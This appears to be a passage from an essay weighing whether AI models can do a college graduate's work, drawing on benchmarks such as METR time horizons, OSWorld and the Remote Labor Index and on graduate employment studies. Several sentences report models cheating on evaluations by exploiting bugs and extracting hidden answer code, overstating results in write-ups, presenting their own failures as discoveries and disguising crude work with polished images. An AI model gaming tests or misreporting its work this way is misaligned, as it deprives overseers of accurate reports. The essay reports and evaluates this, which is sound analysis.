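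A high average can hide serious mistakes. If GPT-5 won 39% of comparisons, it lost at most 61%, so up to 18% of all its work (0.61 × 0.29) was unfit for use and up to 1.8% (0.61 × 0.03) was catastrophic. A full-time employee who spent seven hours on each task would finish about 300 in a year. At GPT-5's rate, up to about five of them would be catastrophes, and no employer would keep that person on just because the other 295 were good.

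People make mistakes too, and benchmarks tend to treat their work as the correct answer. The lawyers in Vals AI's comparison missed nearly a third of the available marks. GDPval's professionals failed to beat Claude Opus 4.1 in almost half of the comparisons, on tasks they had written themselves. But Patwardhan and colleagues did not rate the professionals' losing work for severity, so the 1.8% can't be compared with a human rate. The human rate is probably lower in most of these occupations, because experienced people rarely make mistakes as serious as recommending fraud.

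Mistakes have become harder to spot since then. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that Fable 5.2's weaknesses are no longer simple errors or made-up facts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and then misjudges what the user wanted. In October, Epoch found a worrying case in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. A manager would have to go back through the experiment to find this mistake, whereas a black square on a page is easy to see.

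Someone therefore has to check the work, and checking takes time. In GDPval a professional needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, while GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes to produce one. If the professional redoes the task whenever GPT-5's version is not better, the expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

GPT-5 produced a draft 90 times faster than the professional, but using it would have made the professional only 1.12 times faster overall. GPT-5's drafts need checking, but so does an intern's work, so the small overall gain does not show that GPT-5 falls below the standard of a supervised junior.

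## Long projects, computer use and graduates' jobs

GDPval's tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, and the brief contains nearly everything the worker needs. A graduate's job lasts months, and much of it is finding out what other people want. Aschenbrenner thought that models would need to think longer, use a computer and learn the context of a job before they could do such work. By late 2026, models had improved at all three, though unevenly.

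### Longer tasks

The usual measure of how long a task a model can handle is METR's *time horizon*. METR pays skilled people to attempt a task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. A model then attempts each task six times, reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, and METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the task's length. A simple form of the curve is

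p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length for a person, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model completes a 2-hour task 80% of the time and a 32-hour task 20% of the time.

The horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with an 8-hour horizon doesn't have to work for 8 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success near the horizon depends partly on the task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer would prefer this to random failure, because a manager can learn which tasks to give the model.

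At the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest published time horizon, at 4 hours 49 minutes. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra judged her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

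The horizon is much shorter at higher reliability. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in May 2026 METR put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and about 1.5 hours for 80%. These figures give a slope b of about 0.67. On that curve, a model would complete a 40-hour task 31% of the time, and it would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about 44 seconds. The 44-second figure is illustrative, since METR doesn't have enough very short tasks to measure a 99% horizon. Still, it helps explain how a model can finish a day's programming but still need someone to check its work.

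On 20 November 2026, METR published a new version of the measure with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The work-week figure is presumably the 50% horizon. Metavert puts the 80% horizons of earlier models at between a quarter and a tenth of their 50% horizons. If that ratio still holds, the 80% horizon is now between 4 and 10 hours.

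These numbers are less exact than they look. METR's earlier task set had only 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and none over 30 hours, so METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The new set has longer tasks, but most of its human times are estimates. In June 2026, METR (2026) also found that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on how evaluators treated runs in which the model cheated by exploiting bugs or breaking the rules. In one case, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

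A tenfold increase in the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the progress in 2025 and 2026 was of the harder kind.

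METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, where most graduates would score close to zero, so graduates who can program are a more useful comparison. METR likens its 2-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer with little context could do in 2 hours, and the people it times have about five years' experience on average. In 2025, Opus 4.5 could do about half of the tasks that take these people nearly five hours, so it was already doing the work of a junior programmer. However, METR times only the people who succeed, so a time horizon can't be converted into F.

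### Real requests and judgement

Horizons seem to be far shorter on real work. Ramez Naam, an author and investor, estimated them from data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. According to Faisal's summary, Naam's estimates at 80% success are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer.

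Naam is probably right that METR's tasks are tidier than real ones, because METR found that agents do worse on messy tasks. But his ratios compare internal data with an extrapolation from a general index of AI ability, and the extrapolation adds error. The ratios also lack a human baseline. Requests from OpenAI researchers are often difficult, some may be impossible, and a new graduate would fail many of them too.

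The November update also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result is weak evidence against the forecast, because few graduates could design an evaluation that METR would use. The second is stronger evidence, because judging an argument is closer to what a degree is supposed to teach. However, METR has only a few tasks of this kind, and models are improving at them. Claude Opus 5.5's evaluation designs were "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

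### Using a computer

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test of computer use. It has 369 tasks in ordinary software such as browsers, spreadsheets and email, and a program checks whether the agent has left the computer in the right state. The human baseline is unusually relevant to the forecast because it comes from computer science students who had not seen the tasks. They completed about 72%, while the best model at the time completed about 12%.

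Anthropic reported 66.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, slightly below the students' score. OpenAI reported 75.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026 on a corrected version of the benchmark. Models therefore passed the students between the forecast's two possible deadlines, though the changes to the benchmark make the comparison inexact. An average score also does not show how many of the students the model beat.

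OSWorld mostly tests short tasks, and professional software is harder. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* still described operating such software as one of agents' weakest skills. To check a 3D design, for instance, an agent has to open the file in the right program and inspect the shape from several sides. A graduate without training in 3D design would also struggle, but could probably learn the program in a few weeks.

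### Learning a job

ORGWorld, a benchmark from December 2026, tests whether an AI agent can complete a simulated nine-hour workday, handling changing responsibilities and following the organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models completed less than 20%, so this ability is new and few models have it.

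If each day's outcome were independent, an agent that succeeded on 69.6% of days would get through a five-day week without a failed day only 16% of the time (0.696⁵). Most employers would find that frustrating, but new graduates have failed days too, and comparing them with the agent requires knowing how often.

Poor memory explains some of the difficulty. GPT-6 Astra did better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when software preserved its reasoning between moves, so better record-keeping can sometimes make a model look much more able to learn. But a game ends quickly, and Aschenbrenner's new hire needed a month to become useful. A simulated day is far too short to test that kind of learning, and Epoch's test of its own work did not measure whether models improved at the job over time.

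### Whole projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on long projects that involve professional software and a client's brief. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark has 240 projects from the freelance market, including architecture, video animation, data analysis and game development. Professionals spent more than 6,000 hours on them, or about 25 hours per project. An agent does the whole project, and human evaluators decide whether a client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's, so ties count in the agent's favour.

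The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index appeared in October 2025. GPT-5.2, which came out that December, also scored 2.5%, so there was hardly any progress before the forecast's earlier deadline. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had the best rate, 16.1%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The Center for AI Safety, which co-developed the index, gives 15.8% for the same model. Fable 5 has had two successors since July, and the best models can probably do better by now.

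The agents worked in good conditions, with up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs each. A second agent criticised each agent's work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget for Fable 5 was $150 per project, and the average project was worth about $600, based on the $144,000 total in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

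Some of the failures would be hard to forgive in an employee. One project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a picture attractive enough that a client who looked at nothing else might have paid for it, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no textures.

The models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed increased. Transcribing music is quick for a skilled person, but the models couldn't do it, while they took minutes to make some digital art that would take a person hours. METR's curve therefore doesn't fit this work, and a one-week horizon in programming is poor evidence that a model can do a week of other work.

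Fable 5's 84% failure rate comes from comparing its work with that of the freelancer a client had paid to do each project, while the forecast compared AI with college graduates. Most graduates can't model a ring in 3D or animate an advertisement. A random graduate who attempted all 240 projects would be very unlikely to produce professional-quality results on 38 of them, so Fable 5 very likely outpaced most graduates on the index as a whole. The comparison is much less favorable to AI if each project goes to a graduate trained in that field, which is how hiring works.

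The same ambiguity affects a test from the University of California, Berkeley, that covers more than 50 industries. The College Fix's *'Far from human level'* (2026) reported in July that popular models scored below 25%, but no graduate knows 50 industries either. High scores would also be limited evidence, because projects like those in the Remote Labor Index are well-defined and fairly self-contained. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that even very good results on such projects would not imply that AI could automate a profession from end to end.

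Two tests of AI research set a higher standard still. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions with unpublished answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. In October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

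Most graduates could do neither task, and many could not have done the engineering. These failures therefore count against Aschenbrenner's view that an automated researcher was plausible by 2027, but hardly against his forecast about graduates. They fit his description of AI as a junior software engineering intern. An intern may build what a supervisor asks for but draw the wrong conclusion from it, and a good supervisor expects to catch such mistakes.

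### Graduates' jobs

If AI outpaces graduates, employers might hire fewer of them. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for this in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers.

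A general downturn could also raise graduates' unemployment, so Fairlie and Wu used two comparison groups, older graduates and young people without degrees. Their estimate is

(graduates in 2026 − graduates before) − (comparison group in 2026 − comparison group before).

If recent graduates' unemployment rose from 7% to 9% while the comparison group's rose from 4% to 5%, the estimate would be one percentage point. In the real data, the analysis found no significant increase relative to either comparison group. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not searching for one raised the rate by nearly two points but did not reveal an increase in 2026.

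The method would not detect an effect that was equal for recent graduates and the comparison groups, and a few months of survey data may be too little to detect a small effect. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that allowed remote work. An AI "drop-in remote worker" would take those jobs first, but companies moving remote jobs abroad could also explain the higher unemployment.

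A Stanford study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen points the other way. It used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, and its first version, from August 2025, found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Both studies could be right, because a graduate who can't find a programming job and becomes a shop manager isn't counted among programmers but isn't unemployed either. The Stanford study also includes young workers without degrees, and Fairlie and Wu cite other researchers who attribute the weak job market for young workers to causes other than AI.

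Neither study tests whether models are more capable than graduates. Capable models will lead a company to hire fewer graduates only if it adopts them, finds them cheaper even after paying someone to check their work, and doesn't use the savings to take on more work. A company might also cut hiring because its managers expect AI to improve, even if current models are not good enough. Graduate employment can therefore fall before the forecast comes true or stay the same afterwards.

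Adoption is already wide but seems shallow. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that close to 53% of the population used generative AI within three years of its mass-market launch. But Lutz (2026) reports in *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI* that workers who use AI on the job said in August 2026 that it saved them about 2% of their time, which is about 48 minutes in a 40-hour week.

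Aschenbrenner predicted this kind of lag in *Situational Awareness*. He expected companies to take longer to integrate the intermediate models than AI labs would take to unhobble them, so much of the economic value would arrive suddenly, with the drop-in remote worker. US unemployment of 4.1% in October 2026 is consistent with this, but equally consistent with models being much less useful than he thinks. Before 2027/28, employment figures can't show which explanation is right.

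Aschenbrenner now describes AI as far more capable at work than an intern. He told The New Yorker in November that two employees at his fund do the work of about 60 software engineers, and predicted that "agent swarms", hundreds of agents working together, will soon do most white-collar work. The 60-engineer figure is an investor's estimate of his own firm's productivity, and Lutz gives no measurement to support it.
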